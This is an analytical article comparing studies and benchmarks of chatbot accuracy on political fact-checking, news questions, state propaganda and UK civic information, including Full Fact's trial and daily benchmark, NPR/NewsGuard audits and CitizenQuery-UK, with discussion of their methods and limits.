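*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of what happens when models don't have to find the fact check themselves. The researchers gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and October 2024. The main comparison covers 6,137 claims. Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that it didn't have enough information.

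The researchers scored the predictions with macro F1, on which a perfect score is 1. For the "False" rating, precision is the share of a model's "False" labels that match PolitiFact's verdict, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's "False" claims that the model labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a model must do well on both to score well. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, and each rating counts equally however many claims it covers.

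Without search or other help, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models designed to reason at length before answering gained only 0.06 on average. The researchers then used an older OpenAI model to write short summaries of PolitiFact's articles, stored more than 24,000 of them in a database and supplied the closest matches with each claim. The table shows the scores for the four models they tested with and without web search, using six summaries per claim.

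| Model | No help | Web search | Summaries | Web search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from web search moderate, but its effect differed greatly between companies. Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models. GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, while the Gemini models almost never included a link. Extra search results also don't necessarily help a model that already has the answer. GPT-4o mini did worse with search and summaries together than with summaries alone, although the version with search was a separate release.

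The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across all models and settings. This average is so high partly because most models started from a very low score. GPT-4o's score rose by about 240% without search but only 21% with search, where it had less room to improve. The 21% figure is a better guide to what a chatbot with a working search tool might gain.

A more serious problem is that every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. For 98% of the claims, the six summaries supplied included the right one, so a model could score well by matching the claim to its summary and copying the rating. Most of the models could do this reliably, but the results don't support the researchers' broader conclusion that the main limitation is access to information and not reasoning, because PolitiFact had already done most of the reasoning.

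Full Fact's articles also state a conclusion, so a chatbot could correct itself by copying it. But the chatbot would first have to complete all the earlier steps, which the database made almost trivial. The PolitiFact claims were in text, so the models didn't have to work out whether two pictures were the same. Most of the claims had also been public for years, so the test is closer to Full Fact's second round than to its first.

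All 15 models predate those in Full Fact's trial. In newer studies, the effect of search still depends heavily on the type of question. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a test that included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, search did not meaningfully improve factual accuracy. Walters and colleagues found that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points on true-or-false claims about facts that had changed after the models' training ended. Models without search often had no way of knowing those answers, and the same is true for questions about a picture made last week.

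### Fact checks in training data

A fact check can also influence a chatbot through its training, without any search. According to NPR, Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they are in its training data. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint with the same finding, tested four leading models on 63 fabricated stories from eight state-backed influence operations. It covers 2,268 answers, an average of nine per model for each story.

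The models correctly rejected the story in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The remaining 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. The models correctly rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% for the rest.

That gap may not come entirely from the fact checks. Fact checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract other news coverage, so the models may have had more reliable material about them. In the preprint's analysis, the models echoed the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during their training. This is one sign that the fact checks themselves mattered, but this part of the analysis was exploratory.

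Other evidence suggests that models remember how old claims turned out. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked a model to judge 2,554 claims without giving it any evidence. When they replaced the names of people, places and organisations with neutral labels, the share of true claims it judged true fell from 42% to 13%, apparently because it had lost the cues that helped it recall the outcome.

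Training is too slow to explain corrections that appeared within days of a fact check. It could affect later models, whose training text may include the articles Full Fact published during the trial. Propaganda can enter training data in the same way. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) points out that a company can block an unreliable site when its chatbot searches the web, but has no equivalent remedy once the site's text is in the training data.

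### Whether the fact checks caused the corrections

An answer that was wrong before publication and right afterwards may have changed for a reason other than the fact check. Chatbots often choose each word partly at random, and developers control the amount of randomness with a setting called temperature. At higher temperatures, the model picks less likely words more often, and one different word early in a reply can lead to a different conclusion.

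In October 2023 Makhortykh and colleagues gave three chatbots 28 prompts about the war in Ukraine, four times each. For some chatbots, the accuracy of repeated answers differed more than half the time. Alyukov and colleagues found much less variation in 2025. Repeated answers disagreed about the false claim in 3% to 4% of cases for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, but in 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also in Full Fact's trial.

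Even a 17% disagreement rate is enough to produce many apparent corrections. If Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100 questions twice each, about 13.5 of the first answers would be wrong at that study's error rate. About 17 of the pairs would disagree, and the wrong answer would come first in half of those, or 8.5. So about 8.5 of the 13.5 wrong answers, or 63%, would be followed by right ones without any new information. The estimate rests on only 13 prompts and a different set of claims, so the true figure for Full Fact's questions could be much higher or lower.

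However, chance should also have turned about 8.5 right answers into wrong ones. Full Fact lists no such case. Every wrong answer in the second round came from a model that had already made a mistake about the same claim. Full Fact doesn't say whether staff repeated all the questions or only those that a model had got wrong. If they repeated them all, chance can't explain why so many errors disappeared and so few new ones replaced them. If they repeated only the ones a model had got wrong, chance could explain much of the improvement.

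Other publications may also have helped improve the answers. Lead Stories checked the fake Iranian funeral picture, for example, and BOOM had covered the market fire. Some sites republish Full Fact's work, so a chatbot could have relied on the charity's findings while citing another page. News reports unrelated to a fact check can also settle a claim as more facts emerge.

Lu and Setiawan's study gives a rough idea of how much later material helps. They excluded fact-checking sites and compared a model's accuracy with and without evidence published after each claim. On one set of claims, accuracy was 84.4% with the later evidence and 78.2% without it. Only about half of that gap came from hindsight. The rest arose because removing later and undated pages left the model with less to read. On a second set, where very little of the evidence was newer than the claim, accuracy was almost the same.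 Ordinary later reporting could therefore have corrected some of the answers in Full Fact's trial, but these results don't suggest it would have corrected most.

Companies can also change a model or its search system without announcing it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists such updates, new debunks and differences between users among the reasons why repeating its tests can give different results. After NPR shared failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. In Full Fact's trial, unannounced updates were most likely to affect ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, because the charity hadn't specified exact versions. But the gap between the two questions was short, so an update is unlikely to have arrived during it for claim after claim.

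The corrections that cite Full Fact are the best evidence that its articles changed the chatbots' answers. The charity describes four: Grok's answers about the ambulances and the Artemis II picture, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer about Katie Hopkins, and another Gemini model's answer about the Earth images. In each case the model reversed its wrong answer and cited an article published after it gave that answer. For the Ryanair picture, the Green Party video and the Manchester lease, Full Fact reports that the answers improved but doesn't say which sources the models used.

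A model can generate an answer and then attach a source that happens to agree with it, so a citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the source. Walters and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which up to 57% of citations were of this kind, though it used only one openly available model and deliberately altered documents. This is less likely to explain Grok's second answer about the ambulance picture. Grok had first called the picture real, and Full Fact's article gave specific reasons to reject it, including the number of ambulances and the buildings behind them. If Grok's second answer repeated those details, it almost certainly drew on the article. Full Fact could settle this by publishing the complete replies.

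## How the trial compares with other tests of chatbots

On 30 August 2026, two days after Full Fact published its list of errors, the American broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" at rejecting foreign propaganda. In an experiment it ran with NewsGuard, six chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. This does not contradict Full Fact's warning against relying on chatbots as a foolproof way to check claims, since they still failed to debunk the stories about a quarter of the time.

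### Fifteen falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran

NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact check of each. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and one that assumed the story was true and asked why it had happened. In mid-July, NewsGuard put all 30 questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 answers. All six chatbots had web access.

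One of the leading questions was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets had blamed Ukraine. All the chatbots pointed out the mistake in the question.

NPR then checked three things about each answer: whether it began by giving an accurate yes or no or challenging the false assumption, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that passed all three checks was a debunk, and one that failed all three was a complete failure. NPR called anything in between "muddled" and counted it as a kind of failure too.

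An answer from Meta AI shows why the middle category matters. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. The real source was a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian websites had spread. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in its sixth paragraph and again at the end. NPR didn't accept this as a debunk.

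For the comparison with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though the rule for search results favors search engines, since one good link is enough for a pass even if most people would click on a bad one.

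The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Across Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, the summaries debunked the false stories more than half the time, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, while Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them. The two results cover different sets of questions, because Google produced a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half.

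Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unlike normal use. It didn't repeat the complaint it made to Full Fact about a developer channel, and that complaint wouldn't have applied to this test. A test of how chatbots handle propaganda has to ask about propaganda, though such questions probably are rare. Google also told NPR that some of the responses had already been updated, and the same could have happened before Google retested Full Fact's claims.

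### Why the same error rate can look good or bad

The chatbots NPR tested may not have done better than those in Full Fact's trial. The error rate in Full Fact's trial could be close to the quarter that fell short in NPR's test or far below it, depending on how many claims Full Fact tested.

Much of the contrast comes from what each organisation compared the chatbots with. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a teacher whose students got three-quarters of these questions right with a search engine "would be ecstatic". Full Fact compared the answers with what its own reporters had established, and by that standard a confident mistake is a failure however well the chatbot did on other questions. NPR's comparison is more useful for choosing between a chatbot and a search engine, while Full Fact's is more useful for deciding whether a chatbot's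 answer still needs checking.

The questions also differed. Some of NPR's stories had been circulating for months, so most had probably attracted news coverage or fact checks by July, while Full Fact asked its first question before publishing its own article. NPR's questions were about stories that could be checked using text, but most of the chatbots' errors in Full Fact's trial concerned pictures or videos. When NewsGuard uploaded Sora videos without their logo, three of the same chatbots failed to identify most of them as fake.

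NPR also judged only the gist and central facts of each answer, so it might well have passed the answer in which Gemini was correct about Prince William but added a false remark about King Charles.

### Questions whose answers are in the news

Suzgun and colleagues, whose analysis of failed searches appears earlier, ran a much larger test of a different skill. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each day's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, each about a specific detail such as a date, a place or a number. The researchers sent all 2,100 questions to six models by API, with web search on.

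They also tested four of the models on 100 English questions that each contained a deliberate mistake, known as a false premise. The last two columns of the table show those results.

| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
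| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The chatbots scored high on ordinary questions about events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier. When other researchers introduced a similar test in 2022, the best systems scored about 60%.

The multiple-choice format raised the chatbots' scores. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% or 71% without them. Grok's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by about 22. People don't normally give a chatbot five possible answers, so the lower figures are closer to everyday use.

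However, the marking was sometimes harsh. One question asked for the average American audience of the television series Dawson's Creek. Grok calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season and chose "five million". The BBC article had given about six million, so Grok lost the mark, although its answer was at least defensible.

All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. They often found an English page on the same subject but with different details, and answered from that. Something similar may have happened with Full Fact's miscaptioned footage from Armenia or Poland, for which the best evidence may not have been in English.

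### How Grok can score 95% and still lead Full Fact's list

Grok came second in the BBC test, yet it appears in 23 of Full Fact's 33 first-round entries. The number of claims Full Fact asked Grok about could be part of the explanation. Getting 23 wrong out of 300 would be an error rate of 7.7%, not far above Grok's 5% on the BBC questions, while 23 out of 50 would be 46%.

That can't explain why Grok beat GPT-5 by ten points in the BBC test but made 23 mistakes to GPT-5's nine in Full Fact's trial. Unless Full Fact put far more questions to Grok, something about the questions themselves must have caused the reversal.

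The most obvious possible explanation for the difference is that Full Fact's trial included images and videos, while the BBC test had none. Of Grok's 23 first-round mistakes, 20 concerned images or videos. Excluding visual errors, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made three mistakes, so Grok doesn't stand out.

Search probably matters too. On the US and Canadian questions, Grok averaged 0.8 mistakes a day out of 25 questions with search on and 12.2 with it off. Of the models tested, Grok got worse by the most without search and GPT-5 by the least. A model that depends this heavily on search results should do well when the best match for a question is a news report, but badly when it is a viral post. No one has tested this directly by giving Grok both kinds of question with identical settings.

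Grok may also have had better access to the source of the BBC questions. In Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), it cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for Gemini Flash, 4.1% for Gemini Pro and 0.2% for GPT-5. The BBC restricts the programs that AI companies use to collect its pages, and the researchers suspect that Grok's developer, xAI, follows such limits less strictly. Models could get the mark using any source with the right detail. Access to the original article must have helped, but it would do little for someone asking about a new picture on X.

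xAI's published instructions for Grok encourage it to search X widely for fast-moving events. If those instructions applied in Full Fact's trial, Grok may have been searching the network where some of the false claims were spreading. But xAI uses different instructions for different versions of Grok, and Full Fact reached it by API, so this remains speculation.

The two tests may have used different versions of Grok. Suzgun and colleagues specified a version from July 2025, whereas Full Fact asked for Grok 4 without saying which version.

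### When the question contains a mistake

Full Fact's reporters worded their questions neutrally, but many people ask chatbots about things they already half believe or have misremembered. Suzgun and colleagues imitated this with false-premise questions, which change one detail of a real story. After the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson died aged 84, for example, they asked for the birth name of his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., who they said had died at that age. GPT-5 gave a version of the son's name and didn't mention that he was alive.

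These questions had six options, including one for rejecting the question, so guessing would score about 17%. GPT-5 scored 19%. Grok did best even though it noticed fewer of the mistakes than Gemini or Claude, because its searches often led it to the right facts.

Claude showed the opposite pattern, noticing 78% of the mistakes but picking the correct option only 46% of the time. An ordinary conversation has no options to pick from, and learning that the question is wrong is already useful to a reader. The accuracy column may therefore make Claude and Gemini look worse than they would to a user.

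Half of NPR's questions also contained a false premise, yet the chatbots it tested debunked about three-quarters of the stories overall. NPR ran its test five months later, so newer models may account for part of the gap. The falsehoods were also very different. NPR used public stories that a government or its supporters had promoted, and a search could find articles debunking them. The altered BBC questions contained small errors invented for the test, so no one had published a correction, and the model had to detect that the question didn't match the news.

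A new fake picture of a real event, such as the Ryanair one, poses much the same difficulty, so NPR's result is a poor guide to how chatbots handle a picture in the first few hours after it appears.

### Malicious questions and NewsGuard's regular audits

Besides neutral and leading questions, NewsGuard's regular audits include a third kind, which imitates a malicious user who wants help spreading a false claim. In a separate test of voice assistants, for instance, NewsGuard asked for a script that presented the claim as true. Across all three kinds of question, ChatGPT repeated false claims in 13 of 60 tests and Gemini in 14 of 60.

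NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard argues that its audits should include malicious questions because propagandists use chatbots this way. But such questions mostly measure whether a company's safeguards work, since someone who asks for a fake news script already knows what they want. Full Fact tested whether chatbots mislead people who want the truth.

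The results also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25%, down from 40% in June. The July figure combines false claims (20%) and non-responses (5%). In August 2025, 35% of answers contained false claims, which NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared with 18% in August 2024. Had NewsGuard used July's 20% instead of August's 35%, it would have found hardly any increase. In an audit of only ten claims, each claim accounts for a tenth of the result, so the effect of one unusually difficult claim can be mistaken for a trend.

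Refusals can also distort a comparison. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, reported that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive. Full Fact's list covers only false statements, so it doesn't count refusals.

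NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this subject because it now offers its own chatbot, which it promotes as drawing only on news and information sites it rates as reliable. That is a reason to prefer results that outsiders can check against the original answers, though it doesn't invalidate NewsGuard's audits.

### One wrong detail in a long answer

In May 2026 the American start-up Forum AI published a study with a much more alarming headline claim, that an answer from a leading chatbot about the US midterm elections had a 90% chance of being seriously flawed. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the company put 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, health, money and other subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. AI judges, calibrated against experts' opinions, marked 12,542 answers.

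The 90% failure rate combines factual errors, political bias and poor sources. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. So about 54% of the answers failed only because of bias or poor sources.

A chatbot can do well in one of those categories and badly in another. ChatGPT cited state-controlled media in 51% of its answers about foreign policy, more than any other chatbot, but made the fewest factual errors overall. Citing state media isn't always a fault. In NPR's experiment, ChatGPT helpfully warned a user that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media and related accounts.

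Across all subjects, about 30% of the answers contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Some errors were serious, such as Gemini's statement that certain health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by 65% to 67% when the approved average was about 22%. Others were minor, such as a share price that was wrong by a few dollars.

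Grok's 43% in Forum AI's test and its 95% in the BBC test measure different things. Each BBC question asked for one fact, while Forum AI looked for any mistake in a whole answer. Suppose a chatbot gets each fact right 95% of the time and writes answers containing ten facts each. If the mistakes are independent, about 60% of its answers (0.95^10) would be entirely correct, and the other 40% would contain at least one error. Real mistakes aren't independent, and the number of facts varies, but the example shows that the same chatbot could produce both results.

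Forum AI's judges agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. Their 14% disagreement rate is higher than ChatGPT's error rate, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably too large for judging errors alone to explain. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data.

In an earlier study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. A third had serious problems with sources, and a fifth had major problems with accuracy, such as invented or outdated information.

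The questions were ordinary, such as whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. DW (2025), one of the broadcasters involved, says the journalists didn't know which chatbot had written each answer. Full Fact doesn't mention a similar precaution. DW also found a minor improvement since a BBC study eight months earlier, in which more than half of the answers had significant problems.

### The tests side by side

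The table gives each result as an error rate where possible. NewsGuard, Forum AI and the EBU don't say in their public summaries whether they used apps or APIs.

| Test | Who chose the questions | Was a debunk already online? | Material and channel | What counted as an error | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact, first round | Its reporters, from claims they were checking | Not from Full Fact, but sometimes from others | Mostly about pictures and videos, by API | A major false statement anywhere in the answer | Unknown | 60 wrong answers about 33 claims |
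| NPR and NewsGuard | Their researchers, from state-backed falsehoods | Probably, in most cases | Text, entered by hand into chatbots | Anything short of a full debunk | 180 | About 25% |
| Suzgun and colleagues, ordinary questions | An AI model, from that day's BBC news | Not needed, as the news contained the answer | Text, by API | The wrong option out of five | 12,600 | 4% to 31%, depending on the model |
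| Suzgun and colleagues, false premises | An AI model, which altered real stories | No | Text, by API | The wrong option out of six | 400 | 30% to 81%, depending on the model |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Its analysts, from false claims in the news | In some cases | Text | Repeating the false claim | 330, with three questions per claim | More than 28% |
| Forum AI | The company, on news and current affairs | Rarely relevant | Text | Any factual error | 12,542 | About 30% |
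| EBU and BBC | Broadcasters, from common news questions | Rarely relevant | Text | A major accuracy problem | More than 3,000 | About 20% |

Four of these results lie between 20% and about 30%, but the similarity is largely a coincidence because the tests counted different things. Forum AI's 30% includes otherwise sound answers with one wrong figure, while NewsGuard's 28% includes scripts that a chatbot wrote because someone asked for propaganda. The results therefore don't show that chatbots get roughly a quarter of answers wrong whatever people ask.

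The figures don't show a trend over time either. The EBU and BBC study found major accuracy problems in a fifth of answers in 2025, and Forum AI found errors in 30% in 2026, but the second study counted smaller mistakes and included different chatbots. Chatbots could have improved a great deal between the two studies despite the higher figure in 2026.

Combining the tests into a ranking is just as unsafe. ChatGPT was the most accurate of four chatbots in Forum AI's study, while GPT-5 came fifth of six in the BBC test. Some of that difference may come from the model, since Forum AI's examples include the newer GPT-5.5. Grok did very well on the BBC questions, but it came last in Forum AI's study and made more of the mistakes listed in Full Fact's trial than any other chatbot. Anyone using these results to choose a chatbot would need to know whether they wanted a fact from today's news, a long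 explanation or a verdict on a picture.

Comparisons within a single test are much safer than comparisons between tests, because the questions and marking stay the same. One example is NPR's finding that chatbots left falsehoods unchallenged less often than search engines did, though it covers only 15 stories. Another is the BBC test's comparison of chatbots with search on and off. The false-premise result is slightly weaker because the altered questions had an extra option, but that can't explain GPT-5's fall from 88% to 19%.

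The best match for Full Fact's trial would be a test that uploaded new viral pictures to the chatbots' apps before anyone had published a debunk, and then published every answer. NPR's experiment tested the chatbots as people use them and had a known total, but its stories were older and didn't depend on recognising an image. Full Fact used new pictures and videos, but it tested the chatbots through APIs and hasn't published its total.

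## Full Fact's daily benchmark on UK civic questions

In its August article, Full Fact argued that no independent system existed for checking, in the public interest, whether AI services give accurate and timely information. It was building a benchmark to do this. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers, which lets testers compare models and track them over time. Full Fact puts the same benchmark questions to leading models every day, whereas the questions in its trial changed with the news. It published the first benchmark results in October 2026.

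### Five criteria

| Criterion | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Makes claims that people can verify, invents nothing and represents the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Admits uncertainty and limitations, names good sources and separates fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Gives current information and recognises when the model's knowledge may be out of date |
| Consistency | Stays materially the same from day to day and however the user words the question |
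| Civic responsibility | Gives a balanced account of democratically important questions, doesn't amplify misinformation and helps people take part |

The trial's list of errors covered little beyond the first of these. The others can conflict, so a single combined score would be hard to interpret. For example, a model that repeats last year's benefit rate every day for ten weeks is perfectly consistent, while one that switches to the new rate on the day it takes effect is not.

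Some criteria are also easier to mark than others. The figure an answer gives for a weekly payment is either right or wrong, but two careful people could disagree about whether an answer on voter ID is balanced. Full Fact has promised to publish the results in full. An appendix to the first report contains the questions and Full Fact's model answers, so readers who disagree with a mark can check the standard behind it.

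### The first ten weeks

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks of answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. The audit included five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff marked the answers by hand, whereas many larger studies use another AI model for marking.

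The models answered many questions reliably and accurately. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, a much better result than the trial might have suggested. The most likely reason is that official guidance on voter ID or asylum support has been online for years, while the trial's questions were about pictures that nobody had yet examined. But a chatbot can avoid the central falsehood and still get other things wrong, as Gemini did in its answer about Prince William.

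The most serious weakness was timeliness. Chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, or didn't recognise that a policy or figure had changed. They can make this mistake by relying on official websites that are out of date. Asylum seekers in accommodation that provides meals have received £9.95 a week since June 2025, but Stirling Council's website still listed £8.86 more than a year later, according to Full Fact's *Scottish council corrects outdated asylum seeker support figure* (2026).

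Central government has the same problem. The Department for Business and Trade's *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026) describes an AI tool that took information from an abandoned GOV.UK page because the page mentioned charities, even though the main page on registering a company was up to date. In the past hardly anyone would have found the old page, but AI search tools look for pages that match a very specific question. Updating or deleting such pages would prevent some errors without any change to the chatbots.

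Chatbots have given outdated answers to civic questions before. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election* records an answer that gave the threshold for declaring donations to political parties as £7,500, although it had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an American study in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

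Several models in Full Fact's benchmark also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Many public services differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so an answer about prescription charges can be right for England but wrong for Wales. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London research organisation, found an example in a separate test. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, told a pregnant woman she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it isn't available.

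Full Fact found that models varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources. In a handful of cases their answers were also clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. The report's title refers to users getting a wrong answer on Sunday and others getting the right one on Monday. Neither group has any reason to suspect the difference. In the August trial, a change like that could have looked like a correction prompted by a fact check.

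Chatbots don't always give the same answer, even to simple questions. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

### What daily questions fix and what they miss

The benchmark fixes the trial's most basic fault, the lack of a total number of answers. If Full Fact put all 22 questions to five models every day for ten weeks, it collected 7,700 answers and can report errors as a share of them. Because Full Fact repeats the questions, it can also distinguish a model that gets a question wrong once in 70 attempts from one that gets it wrong every time, which it couldn't do in the trial.

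Daily questions could also provide a cleaner version of the trial's second round. When a benefit rate or a voting rule changes, the record will show how many days each model takes to give the new answer and whether it then gives that answer consistently.

But 70 answers to one question test only one piece of knowledge. As with NewsGuard's ten-claim audits, a couple of unusually hard questions could noticeably change a model's score. The results can show how dependable a model is on these subjects, but not its error rate on civic information in general. Publishing the questions also lets a company improve its answers to those 22 without improving anything else. Keeping some questions secret would prevent this, but it would make the benchmark harder for outsiders to check.

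The benchmark's bigger omission is pictures and videos, which caused most of the errors in the trial and were often only days old. Questions written in the summer can't cover a fake that appears in the autumn. A chatbot could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still wrongly accept a new picture like the Ryanair window one, so the benchmark can't replace the trial's questions about new claims.

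### CitizenQuery-UK

The ODI's test, CitizenQuery-UK, covers far more questions about public services, with 22,066 question-and-answer pairs. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) describe in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* how they built it from 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the government's main website. They used an AI model to write questions and reference answers from those pages, with the questions imitating the way people ask for advice on forums such as Reddit. Each question belongs to an imagined person of a particular age, income and home nation.

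That number is the size of the whole collection, but the researchers put 7,355 of the questions to most of the 11 models and only 500 to the four ChatGPT models. The models had no web search, so they had to answer from their training.

Another AI model, Llama 3.1 8B, split every answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. Precision is the share of claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference answer, capped at 1. The score combines the two with the same F1 formula DeVerna and colleagues used in their PolitiFact test. If the reference answer has 10 facts and a chatbot's answer makes 16 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.86.

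The table gives results for six of the models when the researchers supplied no sample answers.

| Model | Average score | Median score | Claims beyond the number in the reference | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.7 | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.923 | 8.4 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 | 0.8% |
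| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 | 1.4% |

The median, or middle score, describes a typical answer. ChatGPT 5.2 has the highest median in the table but only the fifth-highest average, because a minority of very poor answers pulled the average down. Users who get used to the good answers have no warning of the bad ones. For example, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. The Open Data Institute points out that anyone who followed this advice would face needless stress and expense. The models hardly ever gave "I don't know" as an answer.

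The scores may be too high. An average of 0.873 means the marking model must have accepted at least 77% of the claims in Claude's answers, on average, as supported. Yet those answers contained nearly 17 more claims than the references, which averaged about 500 characters. Such short texts seem unlikely to support so many separate claims. Majithia and colleagues compared a sample of the automatic marking with human judgements and found only minor differences. They also acknowledge that Llama 3.1 8B, which marked its own answers as well as the other models', may have favoured its own.

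The ODI overstated its finding that models became briefer and less accurate when researchers gave them examples to follow. This happened with five of the 11 models, some of which lost only about 0.01 points, while five others scored higher with examples.

Both projects have to keep their answers up to date. Majithia and colleagues expect theirs to start going out of date almost immediately because gov.uk changes constantly, and they are developing a way to update them regularly. Full Fact's staff can recheck 22 answers by hand. The ODI's method is better for finding weak subjects among thousands, while Full Fact's is better for following a few important answers from day to day.

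The two benchmarks have broadly similar results, with models usually right but failing unpredictably. The benchmarks aren't wholly independent, since the CitizenQuery paper thanks Full Fact's head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, for his advice.

### Who should test the chatbots

Full Fact argues that AI companies shouldn't be left to judge their own work. It cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC there was now broad agreement that independent auditors were needed. But he was describing auditors with access to the companies' systems. Full Fact works only from the chatbots' answers, so it can find an error but can rarely tell whether the search, the training or the company's instructions caused it.

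Companies' own tests aren't necessarily self-serving. Rojas notes that no Google model came top in Google DeepMind's test of easy questions. But Google DeepMind still chose what to measure, and companies have little reason to publish tests on which their products do badly.

Outside tests can also change what companies work on. Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, told The Star that poor results on news might encourage developers to give such questions the same priority as maths and coding. This depends on companies accepting the results, and both Google and OpenAI responded to Full Fact's trial partly by criticising its method. Companies have less to object to when a benchmark has published questions and a known total.

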